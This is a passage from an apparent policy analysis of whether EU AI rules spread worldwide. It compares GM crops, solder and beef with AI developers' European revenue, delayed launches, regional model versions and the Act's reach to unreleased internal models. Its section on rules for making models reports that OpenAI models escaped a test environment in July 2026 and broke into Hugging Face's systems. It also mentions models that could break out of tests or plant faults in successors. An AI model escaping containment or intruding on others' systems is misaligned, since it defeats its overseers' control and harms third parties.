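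Demand elsewhere then grew so much that the lost sales hardly mattered. American ethanol plants used about 16 million tonnes of maize in the 2000/01 season and about 128 million tonnes ten years later. Most of this growth came too late to explain why farmers kept planting GM maize in 1999, but it does explain why they had no reason to reconsider afterwards.

China imported about 10 million tonnes of soybeans in 2000, overtook the EU as the largest importer within a few years, and bought about 105 million tonnes in 2024. That is seven times the EU's bean imports in 2021/22 and about three times its total soy imports, counting meal as the beans used to make it. The EU had authorised the main GM soybean from the start, so exporters did not need the Chinese market to resist the EU. But if the EU had tried to make foreign growers return to conventional soy, its leverage would have shrunk every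 year.

The main buyer's approval now matters more than Europe's. In 2011, American farmers began planting MIR162, an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss seed company Syngenta, before either the EU or China had approved it. The EU cleared it for import in October 2012, but China had still not done so in November 2013, when its officials began turning away American cargoes that contained it. Prices fell, and farmers, many of whom had never planted the variety, sued Syngenta. The company agreed in 2017 to pay about $1.5 billion. Seed companies have since had a strong reason to wait for Chinese approval before selling a new variety, much as some of them once waited for the EU.

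### How much frontier developers earn in Europe

Anthropic first published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Customers outside the United States supplied about a third of the 2025 total. That third includes Britain, Japan, India and every other foreign market, so the EU's share must have been smaller.

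The share may well have grown. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) said that Europe, the Middle East and Africa was its fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue up more than ninefold in a year. It also announced an office in Milan, which it called its sixth in Europe. Two of the six, in London and Zurich, are outside the EU, but a company preparing to leave the EU would be unlikely to open the other four.

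Other developers' figures are even harder to compare, because they cover different regions and different businesses.

| Company | European figure | Why it is a rough guide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, April to September 2025 | Counts users, most of whom pay nothing |
| Meta | 16% of revenue from the EU, its closest neighbours and Switzerland, late 2024 | Nearly all advertising |
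| Alphabet (Google) | 29% of revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 2024 | Mostly advertising; a much larger region |

OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025, so roughly one in seven may have been in the EU. This is only a guess, because the European figure counts monthly users, which overstates the share, and leaves out people who never used search, which understates it.

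Chinese developers have much less revenue to lose. When the Italian privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Like several of its Chinese competitors, DeepSeek lets anyone download its models for free. It can give up its European customers with little loss of revenue, and Europeans can still run the models on their own computers.

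An American developer that left Europe would lose more than the sales it bills there. The Brussels Times points out that the Act's reach beyond the EU makes Europe hard to ignore for a company with global customers. An American bank with an office in Frankfurt, for example, may prefer a supplier that it can use everywhere. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the roughly 11,900 large customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026.

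### A worked example

Anthropic's accounts are detailed enough for a rough test of whether it should stay in Europe. Sacra puts its revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Adding revenue of about $2 billion from the last three months of 2025 gives $35.3 billion for the 12 months to September 2026.

| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue, year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | Company accounts |
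| EU share of revenue | 15% | Assumed |
| EU revenue | $5.3 billion | Calculated |
| Profit margin on EU sales before compliance | 50% | Assumed |
| *E*, annual EU profit before compliance | $2.65 billion | Calculated |
| *C*, annual cost of complying in the EU | $50 million | Assumed |
| Maximum fine, 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.06 billion | Calculated |

The margin excludes the cost of training models, because Anthropic would train them even without European customers. Before training costs and distributors' share, its gross margin was above 80 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026). Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of its sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Their share lowers the margin by seven or eight points. The assumed 50 per cent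 margin leaves room for European staff and other local costs. The $50 million would pay for about 100 specialists at $300,000 each and $20 million of outside testing.

On these numbers, Anthropic's European profit is about fifty times the cost of compliance. Even if the EU supplied only one per cent of Anthropic's revenue, that profit would be about $177 million, more than three times the cost. Staying is therefore worthwhile even if the assumed share is much too high.

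Fines could make leaving Europe more profitable only in an extreme case. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine every year, Anthropic would still gain by staying as long as the EU supplied more than about 6.3 per cent of its revenue. For any company, a fine of three per cent of worldwide revenue exceeds a year's European profit when the EU's share of revenue multiplied by the profit margin is below three per cent. With a margin of 20 per cent, that happens at any share below 15 per cent. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the maximum is also much lower than three per cent of current revenue, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. A fine in 2026 would use Anthropic's 2025 revenue and could not exceed about $138 million. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, so its maximum would be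 about $392 million.

A shortage of computing power would weaken the case for staying. If Anthropic has too few chips, it could use those freed by leaving Europe to serve customers elsewhere, like the exporter who sends grain to Mexico instead of Spain. Sacra reports that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that supply was tight. If customers elsewhere replaced 80 per cent of the lost European profit, leaving would cost $530 million a year instead of $2.65 billion. That is still ten times the assumed cost of compliance but only half the maximum fine in the table.

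The biggest uncertainty is *C*. Documentation, tests and reports to the AI Office cost little compared with a leading developer's revenue. A demand to withhold a model for six months, or to remove an ability that customers pay for, could cost far more than $50 million. Under their present duties, the leading American developers have strong reason to stay in Europe. The first premise would become doubtful if the AI Office often used its power to restrict models.

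### Products that reached Europe late

A company can stay in Europe and still withhold a particular product, so it repeats the comparison for each release. Companies delayed or withheld several well-known AI products there between 2023 and 2025. In the table, GDPR is the EU's privacy law, and DMA is the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open some services to competitors.

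| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Reason given and law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in Italy only | Throughout | Blocked from 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Order from the Italian privacy regulator; GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy; GDPR |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific law named |
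| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only at first | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts; GDPR |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice | September 2024 | October 2024 | Extra outside review; no specific law named |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | "Unpredictable" regulation; mainly GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Duty to work with competitors' products; DMA |
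| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law named |

Seven of the eight products reached or returned to the EU, after delays of four weeks to about eighteen months. The exception is Meta's vision models, and Meta kept the same exclusion when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta gives these models away, so it lost little direct revenue by excluding European developers, and even a small legal risk in Europe could outweigh that. Companies that charged European customers, or hoped to, had a stronger reason to solve their legal problems.

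The companies' explanations may be self-serving or incomplete. Apple was campaigning against the DMA when it announced its delay in June 2024, and blaming the law put pressure on the Commission. Apple also had a practical reason to wait. Apple Intelligence initially worked only in English, and the update that brought it to European iPhones added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Even without the DMA, many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language.

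None of the companies in the table named the AI Act as the main reason for its delay. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after all these launches. The delays are therefore evidence of how developers respond to European technology law in general. They suggest that companies rarely leave Europe for good but often delay launches there, especially when a regulator objects or the legal position is unclear.

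### Europeans also lose when a product is shut out

The test so far counts only the producer's losses. If the Commission ordered a leading model off the market, European companies that had built products on it would have to replace it, while their foreign competitors would not. A developer that expects the Commission to avoid such damage has less reason to fear an order to withdraw. Inelastic buyers make the European market too valuable for producers to abandon, but they also make the EU's threat to close it less credible, because they would suffer most.

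European livestock farmers' dependence on imported soy led the EU to relax one of its rules. In 2007 the Commission's agricultural department estimated that losing soy from the United States, Argentina and Brazil together would sharply reduce European pork and poultry production. Feed importers pressed the EU to tolerate traces of unauthorised genetically modified crops in feed, and it did so in 2011, although exporters had done nothing to meet the original rule.

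How much Europeans would lose if the EU shut out AI developers depends on how many it excluded at once. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. If the EU excluded only one of them, European customers could switch to the other within weeks or months. They would lose relatively little, while the excluded company would lose billions of dollars in sales to a direct competitor. The EU can therefore credibly threaten to exclude a single developer that refuses to comply.

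The EU's threat to shut out developers that break its rules would be much less credible if all the leading American developers refused to comply together. European customers would then have to rely on Mistral, the EU's most prominent developer, and on Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. But a joint refusal would be hard to sustain, since the first company to return would have the European market for American models almost to itself. Most of these companies signed the Code of Practice, and Meta, which refused to sign, kept selling in Europe.

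The EU would have the least leverage over a developer whose model was far ahead of every alternative, because European customers could not replace the model and the developer would know it. This is also the kind of model the AI Office would most want to examine.

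## The cost of a separate European version

A company that keeps selling in Europe can sell its European version worldwide or keep a second version for other markets. The third premise of the argument for global spread is that keeping two versions costs more than selling one. The difference in cost varies greatly among electronics, grain, beef and AI models, and among the parts of a single AI model.

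### The choice as a formula

The company sells one version everywhere if *F*, the cost of maintaining a separate European version, exceeds *L*, the profit it would lose elsewhere by selling the European version to everyone. Both quantities have several parts:

*L* = added cost outside Europe + lost profit on sales outside Europe

*F* = cost of building a second version + cost of keeping the two apart + cost of policing the boundary

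The added cost might come from a more expensive component in every unit, or from extra staff to check what the product does. The company's past spending on European compliance does not count, because it is the same under either option. Sales fall if customers outside Europe dislike the higher price or the missing features. Some may prefer the European version, which adds sales and makes *L* smaller. Policing means making sure each customer gets the right version. Its cost includes the expected cost of mistakes, which is the chance that the wrong version reaches Europe multiplied by the resulting loss.

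Extending compliance abroad can be expensive even for software companies, which spend heavily on development but little on serving each extra customer. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that compliance can have running costs. Social media companies, for example, need more content moderators as they gain users, and a 2021 estimate put Facebook's total between 15,000 and 35,000. A rule that required people to watch over an AI system might be just as expensive to apply worldwide.

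The figures in the next table are invented. A radio maker sells seven million radios a year outside Europe, and lead-free solder adds five cents to the cost of each radio. A farmers' cooperative sells 100,000 tonnes of non-GM soybeans to European food companies and 900,000 tonnes of soybeans elsewhere. Non-GM beans cost $25 a tonne more to grow, and keeping them separate costs $20 a tonne. An AI developer faces two European requirements: a filter that blocks some answers about biology, and the removal of some documents from the training data.

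| Invented figures, $ million a year | Lead-free radios | Non-GM soybeans | AI: answer filter | AI: changed training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost outside Europe | 0.35 | 22.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Lost profit outside Europe | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| ***L*** | **0.35** | **22.5** | **50** | **60** |
| Building a second version | 2.0 | 0 | 4 | 300 |
| Keeping the two apart | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 45 |
| Policing the boundary | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
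| ***F*** | **3.0** | **2.0** | **10** | **350** |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions | Two versions | One version |

The radio maker would save only $350,000 a year by using leaded solder outside Europe, far less than the cost of a second production line. It would have to sell more than 60 million radios there for the saving to cover that cost.

The cooperative should keep two crops, because separating the European beans costs much less than converting all the others. If *s* is Europe's share of its sales, it should grow only non-GM beans when the cost of converting the other beans, 25(1 − *s*), is less than the cost of separating the European ones, 20*s*. For that to happen, Europe would have to buy more than about 56 per cent of the harvest.

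The AI developer should switch the filter off outside Europe but use the same training data everywhere, so only the training-data requirement spreads. Growth outside Europe could make a separate training run worthwhile. If using the same data reduces the developer's profit outside Europe by three per cent, it loses $60 million a year on a profit of $2 billion. If that profit rose to $12 billion, the loss would be $360 million, and a second training run would pay for itself unless training had also become more expensive.

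### Components, recipes and harvests

Solder shows why manufacturers often prefer to make one version. Traditional tin-lead solder melts at 183°C, while the most common lead-free kind melts at about 217°C. Keeping tin-lead solder for products sold outside Europe would save a few cents per device. But a factory that used both kinds would need different oven settings and separate baths of molten solder, because a little lead contaminates a lead-free bath. It would also need to check that each component could survive the higher temperature, and to keep the two sets of boards apart, because one misplaced batch could put a whole European shipment over the legal limit.

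The choice also depends on what other companies do. Once component makers had switched to lead-free parts for their largest customers, leaded parts became harder to buy. American aerospace and defence companies wanted to keep using leaded parts because pure tin coatings can grow tiny metal "whiskers" that cause short circuits. RoHS did not cover their products, but many had to buy lead-free parts anyway, and some paid specialists to re-coat them with tin and lead. The European rule raised *F* for these buyers by reducing the supply of leaded parts.

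A separate European recipe is usually easier to make than a separate European component. A paint company can mix two formulas in the same tank if it cleans the tank between batches. Having to test, label and store two products still gives it some reason to prefer one, especially if the banned ingredient is cheap to replace. But a modest saving or a better colour may be enough to justify a second recipe.

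Food companies have often made a separate version for Europe. Since July 2010, the EU has required food containing any of six synthetic colours to carry a warning that they may affect children's activity and attention. Several international companies replaced the colours in sweets and cereals sold in Europe but kept them in the American versions. They already had separate factories and recipes for the two markets. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies with existing differences like these to be more likely to respond to a new rule by changing only the European product.

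Farmers and grain handlers can keep GM and non-GM grain separate, but it takes care at every step. The grower buys certified non-GM seed, leaves a gap between fields and cleans the planter and harvester. The local grain store tests each delivery and puts it in a separate bin. Trucks, barges and ships' holds must also be clean, and documents accompany the grain to the buyer. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2000 that segregation would add about 22 cents a bushel to the cost of maize and 54 cents a bushel to the cost of soybeans. These amounts were roughly $9 and $20 a tonne, or about 12 per cent of the price farmers were then receiving.

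Separation adds costs only for the grain that has to be kept apart. If European buyers want a tenth of the harvest without GM material, grain handlers don't have to clean trucks for the other nine-tenths. In manufacturing, by contrast, a second production line costs much the same whether it makes a thousand units or a million.

The permitted level of contamination matters a great deal, because some dust in a truck is harmless under a 0.9 per cent limit, while a few stray grains can ruin a cargo when the limit is zero. In August 2006 American officials announced that traces of a GM rice that no regulator had approved for sale had turned up in ordinary long-grain rice. The EU demanded tests on every cargo, and American rice sales to Europe collapsed. Bayer, the company responsible for the GM rice, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million.

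### Buyers who refused the whole wheat crop

Wheat growers could have segregated a GM crop in much the same way, but their customers did not trust them to do it. In 2002 Monsanto asked American and Canadian regulators to approve a spring wheat that tolerated its herbicide glyphosate. Japanese and European millers warned that they might stop buying North American wheat, including conventional wheat. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then handled all exports from the western provinces, reported that customers for more than 80 per cent of its wheat wanted guarantees that it contained no GM grain.

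Growers can normally segregate their crops and sell GM grain to one customer and conventional grain to another. These warnings mattered because segregation saves no sales if the second customer refuses both, and the lost exports then become part of the cost of having two versions. In 2003 the agricultural economist Robert Wisner estimated that GM wheat could reduce US foreign sales of hard red spring wheat by 30 to 50 per cent and the price by about a third. The lower price would have hurt all growers of that wheat, whether or not they planted the new variety.

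Separating the crops would also have been unusually hard. Canadian grain handlers told classes of wheat apart by how the kernels looked, and the GM kernels looked like the others. People eat wheat directly, so European food companies would have had to label bread made from GM flour.

Monsanto shelved its genetically modified wheat in May 2004. It pointed out that farmers in the United States and Canada were planting about a quarter less spring wheat than in 1997, which made the product less attractive. Japan was also a more important customer than any European country. European labelling rules contributed to the decision, but the Brussels effect does not fully explain it.

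The customers' fears had some basis. In 2013 a farmer in Oregon found a few plants of Monsanto's abandoned wheat in a field, years after the trials had ended. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat until they were satisfied that the grain was free of it.

GM wheat eventually returned through Argentina. In October 2020 the Argentine government approved HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat from the local company Bioceres, on condition that Brazil agreed to import it. Argentina waited for Brazil rather than Europe because Brazil was its largest wheat customer and could do it the most damage. Meanwhile, selected farmers grew the wheat for Bioceres under controls that kept it out of the ordinary harvest. Brazil accepted the flour in November 2021, and Argentina lifted the condition in May 2022. American officials cleared HB4 for planting in August 2024.

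### Cattle raised separately for Europe

The American beef industry was able to produce separate beef for Europe. The EU banned growth hormones in cattle during the 1980s and applied the ban to imported meat from January 1989. The hormones are legal in the United States, where an implant costs a few dollars and makes an animal gain weight considerably faster. Most American producers kept using them and gave up the European market, but some began raising hormone-free cattle for it.

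The US Department of Agriculture runs a programme for producers who raise hormone-free cattle for Europe. It approves the farms, requires records that follow each animal to slaughter, and has the slaughterhouse keep the meat separate. An ear tag is enough to identify each animal, and hormones do not spread between ranches as pollen does between fields. Still, in 1999 European laboratories found hormone residues in about 12 per cent of their samples of supposedly hormone-free American beef. The American authorities suspended the programme and tightened it before shipments resumed.

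The trade has stayed small. The World Trade Organization ruled against the ban in 1998, but the EU kept it and accepted American retaliatory tariffs. In 2009 the two sides agreed on a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle. A later agreement reserved part of the quota for American producers, with their share rising to 35,000 tonnes a year. That share is about 0.3 per cent of American beef production, so the ban has hardly affected how Americans raise cattle.

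The volume is small partly because Europeans buy only part of the animal. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $200 more to raise a steer without hormones, and European customers take 50 kilograms of steaks and roasts from it. If the rest of the meat sells in America at the ordinary price, the seller has to charge an extra $4 a kilogram for the European cuts to recover the $200. Canadian exporters face the same difficulty. Canada obtained a much larger quota in its 2017 trade agreement with the EU and has filled only a small part of it.

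In both cases foreign producers wanted to use a technology that many European customers rejected. Beef producers could use it because European buyers accepted certificates for individual animals, but wheat buyers threatened to reject a country's entire harvest. Whether producers can sell a separate version to Europe therefore depends partly on whether customers and regulators trust that the two versions are kept apart.

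### Early and late forks in AI

AI developers can split off a European version at several stages: choosing what to build, collecting data, training a model on it, fine-tuning the model's behaviour, testing it, and releasing it through an app or an API. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that the earlier the versions split, the more the company has to duplicate.

A developer can split off a European version very late if the rule only requires telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, by adding a line of text for European users. A requirement for less biased training data could force an early split, because the developer might have to collect new data and train the model again. Tesla made a late split after European rules changed, using a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system there and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

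This was a forecast, published in August 2022, when the draft AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought lawmakers might add some, and that a rule affecting how developers trained these models could be very expensive to confine to Europe. They cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million to train. OpenAI's chief executive later said its successor, GPT-4, had cost more than $100 million. Early forks have therefore become much more expensive, as the theory requires.

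Developers now routinely split a model into separate versions late in development. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) provides for several versions of the same model. The developer must describe how their safeguards differ and give some outside testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which may be one trained to be helpful but not to refuse requests. A company that already keeps such a version for testing has done part of the work of making a less restricted model for customers outside Europe.

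Creating the European version after the main training run but before fine-tuning would fall somewhere in the middle on cost. The developer would train one large model and then fine-tune two copies to behave differently. This avoids a second large training run, but the developer has to test both copies and repeat the fine-tuning and tests with each update. For a company that releases a new model every few months, the repeated work could cost more than the original fork.

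A company with a separate European version also has to know which customers are European. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, since a company could check a user's IP address or offer the product in a European app store. They added that strict enforcement would raise the cost, because mistakes would be more expensive. Business customers are harder to sort. An American software company might build a developer's model into a customer-service tool and sell the tool in Germany, while every request reaches the developer from a server in Virginia. The developer would have to rely on its contract with the software company to find out where the model was being used.

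### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing views on how far companies can confine their compliance with the EU's AI rules to Europe. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026) that companies can comply mainly by changing documents. The GDPR, by contrast, led companies to rebuild their systems for storing data and obtaining consent, after which they had no economic reason to maintain weaker systems elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers the full set of risk assessments and disclosures and other customers only what their own laws require. Preparing two sets of documents adds little to what the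 company has already spent on the model.

Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Schwab and colleagues, he accepts that duties to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and that the EU could influence them if it specified the requirements early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda reached a more optimistic conclusion in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Iradukunda argues that signatories will treat the Code as a global minimum because its safety measures all apply to the model, not to the systems other companies build with it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

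Christoph's exception covers exactly the models that the Code's safety chapter regulates, so the two views differ less than they first appear to. They still disagree on how much the chapter now requires developers to change.

Christoph's contrast with the GDPR is too sharp, because the GDPR is a weaker example of an indivisible rule than the argument requires. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, agrees that the difficulty of dividing data flows helped the privacy law to spread. But some companies did divide their users. In 2018 Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. Some American newspapers blocked European readers.

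His argument about the AI Act is stronger. Crum finds the Act is still very procedural, which leaves regulators and companies to settle much of its substance later. Companies can often satisfy a procedure for one market without changing the product for another.

Companies may also save money by preparing one set of compliance documents for several regulators. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) described a compliance team that could prepare documents for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could use. He recommended that the AI Office introduce a standard summary of each evaluation, including which version the testers examined and how much access they had. A regulator in Tokyo could then rely on the summary instead of ordering new tests. Without a common format, the team might have to prepare five different packages.

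A company using METR's sample framework could already write much the same text for the EU and California. Reusing the text would make European documents more common without changing how the company's model behaves.

Iradukunda's argument depends on what it means for a measure to apply to a model. The Code's safety chapter covers providers of models, not providers of AI systems, so its measures legally apply to models. But not all of them change the model's parameters, the numbers set through training. Samwald and colleagues' examples of acceptable safeguards include filters on users' requests and limits on who may use a model. A developer can apply both in Europe and offer the same model without them elsewhere.

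### Which measures a company could confine to Europe

Sorting the Code's main measures by what they change gives a more precise answer. All the entries come from the Code's safety chapter except the one on copyright, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists under a different chapter.

| Measure | What it changes | Could a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
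| Respecting copyright owners' refusals to let developers use their work | Training | Only by training a second model |
| Removing harmful material from training data | Training | Only by training a second model |
| Halting development if the risk is unacceptable | Training | No, if all markets share one model |
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests | Late training | Yes, with a second fine-tuned copy |
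| Filtering requests and answers | Deployment | Yes, if the developer runs the model itself |
| Limiting access to approved users | Deployment | Yes |
| Delaying or withdrawing a release | Deployment | Yes |
| Protecting the model from theft | Deployment and development | No, if all markets share one model |
| Framework, model reports and incident reports | Documents | Yes |

The safety chapter requires few specific changes to training. It lists filtering, fine-tuning and removing harmful training data as examples, from which a developer can choose whatever is appropriate to the risk. A developer may choose a filter over a new training run, partly because it can switch the filter off outside Europe. But the Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. If filters are too easy to evade, the developer may have to change the model's behaviour through training,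 which costs more to confine to Europe.

Copyright may have more effect on training than any single safety measure. Signatories agree to identify and respect copyright owners' refusals to let developers mine their work. If a developer leaves a newspaper's archive out of its training data for this reason, Americans also use a model trained without it. The developer could train a second model with the archive, but a few archives are unlikely to be worth the cost of another run.

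Protecting a model from theft only on European computers would achieve little, because a thief who copies it from a computer in Oregon gets the same model that Europeans use. Samwald and colleagues require a developer to protect a model, including from its own employees, until the developer deletes the model or publishes it for download. They exempt a model that is less capable than one already available to download. For the most capable closed models, protection against theft is probably the clearest safety measure that a developer cannot confine to Europe, even though it doesn't change how the model answers.

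Testing and management are hard to place in the table. If a developer tests the model it sells in Europe and finds that it can help someone make a biological weapon, the finding applies wherever that model is sold. The developer could still correct the problem only in Europe. The Code also expects a large company to put a senior executive who does not run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. A company would find it difficult to limit this role to Europe, because the same research produces the models it sells everywhere. But the new executive may have little influence over what the company does outside Europe.

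Documents are the easiest to confine to Europe. A developer can send a full model report to the AI Office and nothing to any other government, unless another law requires it. But the Code requires public summaries where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anyone can read these, including journalists and the developer's rivals, even in countries that do not require them.

Developers that publish their models for download have fewer ways to keep regional versions separate. Once a user has the model on their own computer, the developer can no longer filter its answers or check where the user lives. Any lasting safeguard has to be part of the model itself, and someone else may remove even that by fine-tuning. If the developer publishes a less restricted version for Americans, Europeans can download it too. A licence that excludes them may protect the developer legally but does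 little to prevent this.

For the models that developers run on their own computers, Christoph and Iradukunda disagree mostly about the safeguards at deployment. Developers can confine these safeguards to Europe, but they may choose not to. Courts in many American states ask whether the maker of a harmful product could have used a reasonable safer design. If courts treat AI models as products, a safer European version would be useful evidence for anyone suing the developer over harm in the United States. Anthropic decided to apply its text watermark worldwide, which also suggests that companies do not always divide a product just because they can.

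Competition could make developers more or less willing to apply a safeguard worldwide. A developer loses fewer customers by doing so if all its rivals do the same. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that companies can more easily adopt the same approach when there are only a few large ones, and that Google and Facebook implemented the EU's voluntary code on hate speech worldwide. Most leading American developers have signed the AI Code, but their customers can switch to Meta or to Chinese models. A safeguard that frustrates paying customers is therefore harder to apply everywhere than one they hardly notice.

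Researchers could test whether a developer runs a separate European version of a model by sending the same requests from Paris and Chicago, through the same kind of account, and comparing the refusals. A consistent difference would reveal a separate version that the developer had not announced. If they found no difference, they would still need to check whether the safeguard was older than the Code before crediting the EU with its spread.

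## Rules on selling and rules on making

Researchers can compare a model's answers in Paris and Chicago only after its developer releases it, but developers often use their best models internally well before then. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public could use it, according to Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A developer could also choose never to release a model. The AI Act's duties for models depend on supplying them to the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far those duties cover what a company does before it releases a model, or if it never releases it.

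### What brings a rule into play

REACH mostly regulates selling. A company that tests a solvent to sell it in Germany also learns about the same solvent it sells in Brazil, wherever the factory is. The EU's restriction on growing GM crops regulates making, so it applies to fields in Europe but not to fields in Iowa.

The hormone ban on imported beef is a rule on both selling and making, because exporters can sell beef in Europe only if the cattle were raised without growth hormones. The ban does not apply to cattle whose meat is sold elsewhere.

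The AI Act's rules for models resemble the beef rule. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), any provider that places a model on the EU market needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. A developer that sold a model only in the United States would not have duties under these rules merely because it trained the model in Finland.

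Limiting the beef rule to meat bound for Europe makes sense because the EU was worried about people eating it. But an AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Someone may steal it, it may break out of a test, or it may introduce faults into the next model while helping to build it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

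### When a model is on the market

Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A Californian developer can do this by letting a company in Lyon use its model over the internet or by publishing the model for Europeans to download.

"Putting into service" is a separate concept that applies only to AI systems. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to someone else for first use, or begins using it itself in the EU.

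Three provisions protect research.

| Provision | What it leaves out of the rules | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service for scientific research and development | This must be their sole purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a model is on the market or a system is in service | Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt |
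| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Ends once the model is on the market |

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as applying only before a model is first deployed, whether inside or outside the company. On this reading, the exemption covers the training run and related experiments, but ends when the company gives its engineers the finished model as a working tool.

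Other parts of the Act apply before a model is released. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. For example, suppose a developer starts a training run on 1 March that it has planned at three times the threshold. It already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission by 15 March, even if it plans to release the model in Europe in October.

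The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, and count the provider's later work as development of the same model.

These provisions are hard to reconcile with the exemptions. If a model in development is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, it is unclear why anyone should have to notify the Commission about it. The most sensible reading is probably that a European release creates the duties, which then cover the model's whole history. A developer that plans to sell in Europe has to run the tests on time because it cannot run them later. If it abandons the plan, most of the duties may never arise.

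### What the Code requires before release

Signatories to the Code of Practice test a model at milestones during development. They can set these milestones by date, by the computing power used so far, or by the number of employees with access to the model. These tests can be lighter than the full evaluation before release.

The Code also covers models that help to build other models. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk that signatories must consider. Pistillo points out that in its report on each model, a company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate others. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026, and it said in *Research acceleration*, published that month,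 that it had met the goal.

According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the Act does not mention near misses, but the Code can require a company to reassess its whole safety framework after one. A model's near escape from a test could therefore lead a signatory to change its procedures, even if the company had no serious incident to report.

But the Code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. The report on a model is due only when the model reaches the market, so the main document for a model kept inside the company is the general framework, which may contain little information about any particular model.

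### The argument that unreleased models are covered

Andrš argued in Lawfare that companies cannot assume that a model is outside the Act because they never release it. Pistillo works through the legal route in the most detail. It has five steps:

1. The Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems into service in the EU.
2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use there.
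3. Frontier developers build their internal models into systems, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work.
4. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.
5. No exemption applies, because the company uses the model for ordinary business and not solely for scientific research.

If all five hold, the internal model carries the same duties as one on sale, including those for systemic risk.

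The claim about tools and permissions is the easiest to accept. A model that writes code for a company's engineers needs access to files, computers and other software. The rest of the argument faces serious objections.

The law covers a company's own use of a system only in the Union. If OpenAI employees in Dublin work with an internal system, OpenAI arguably uses it in the EU. If only employees in San Francisco can open it, OpenAI does not. Even if the argument is right, a company could avoid its consequences by cutting off its European staff's access, which would cost far less than giving up European customers.

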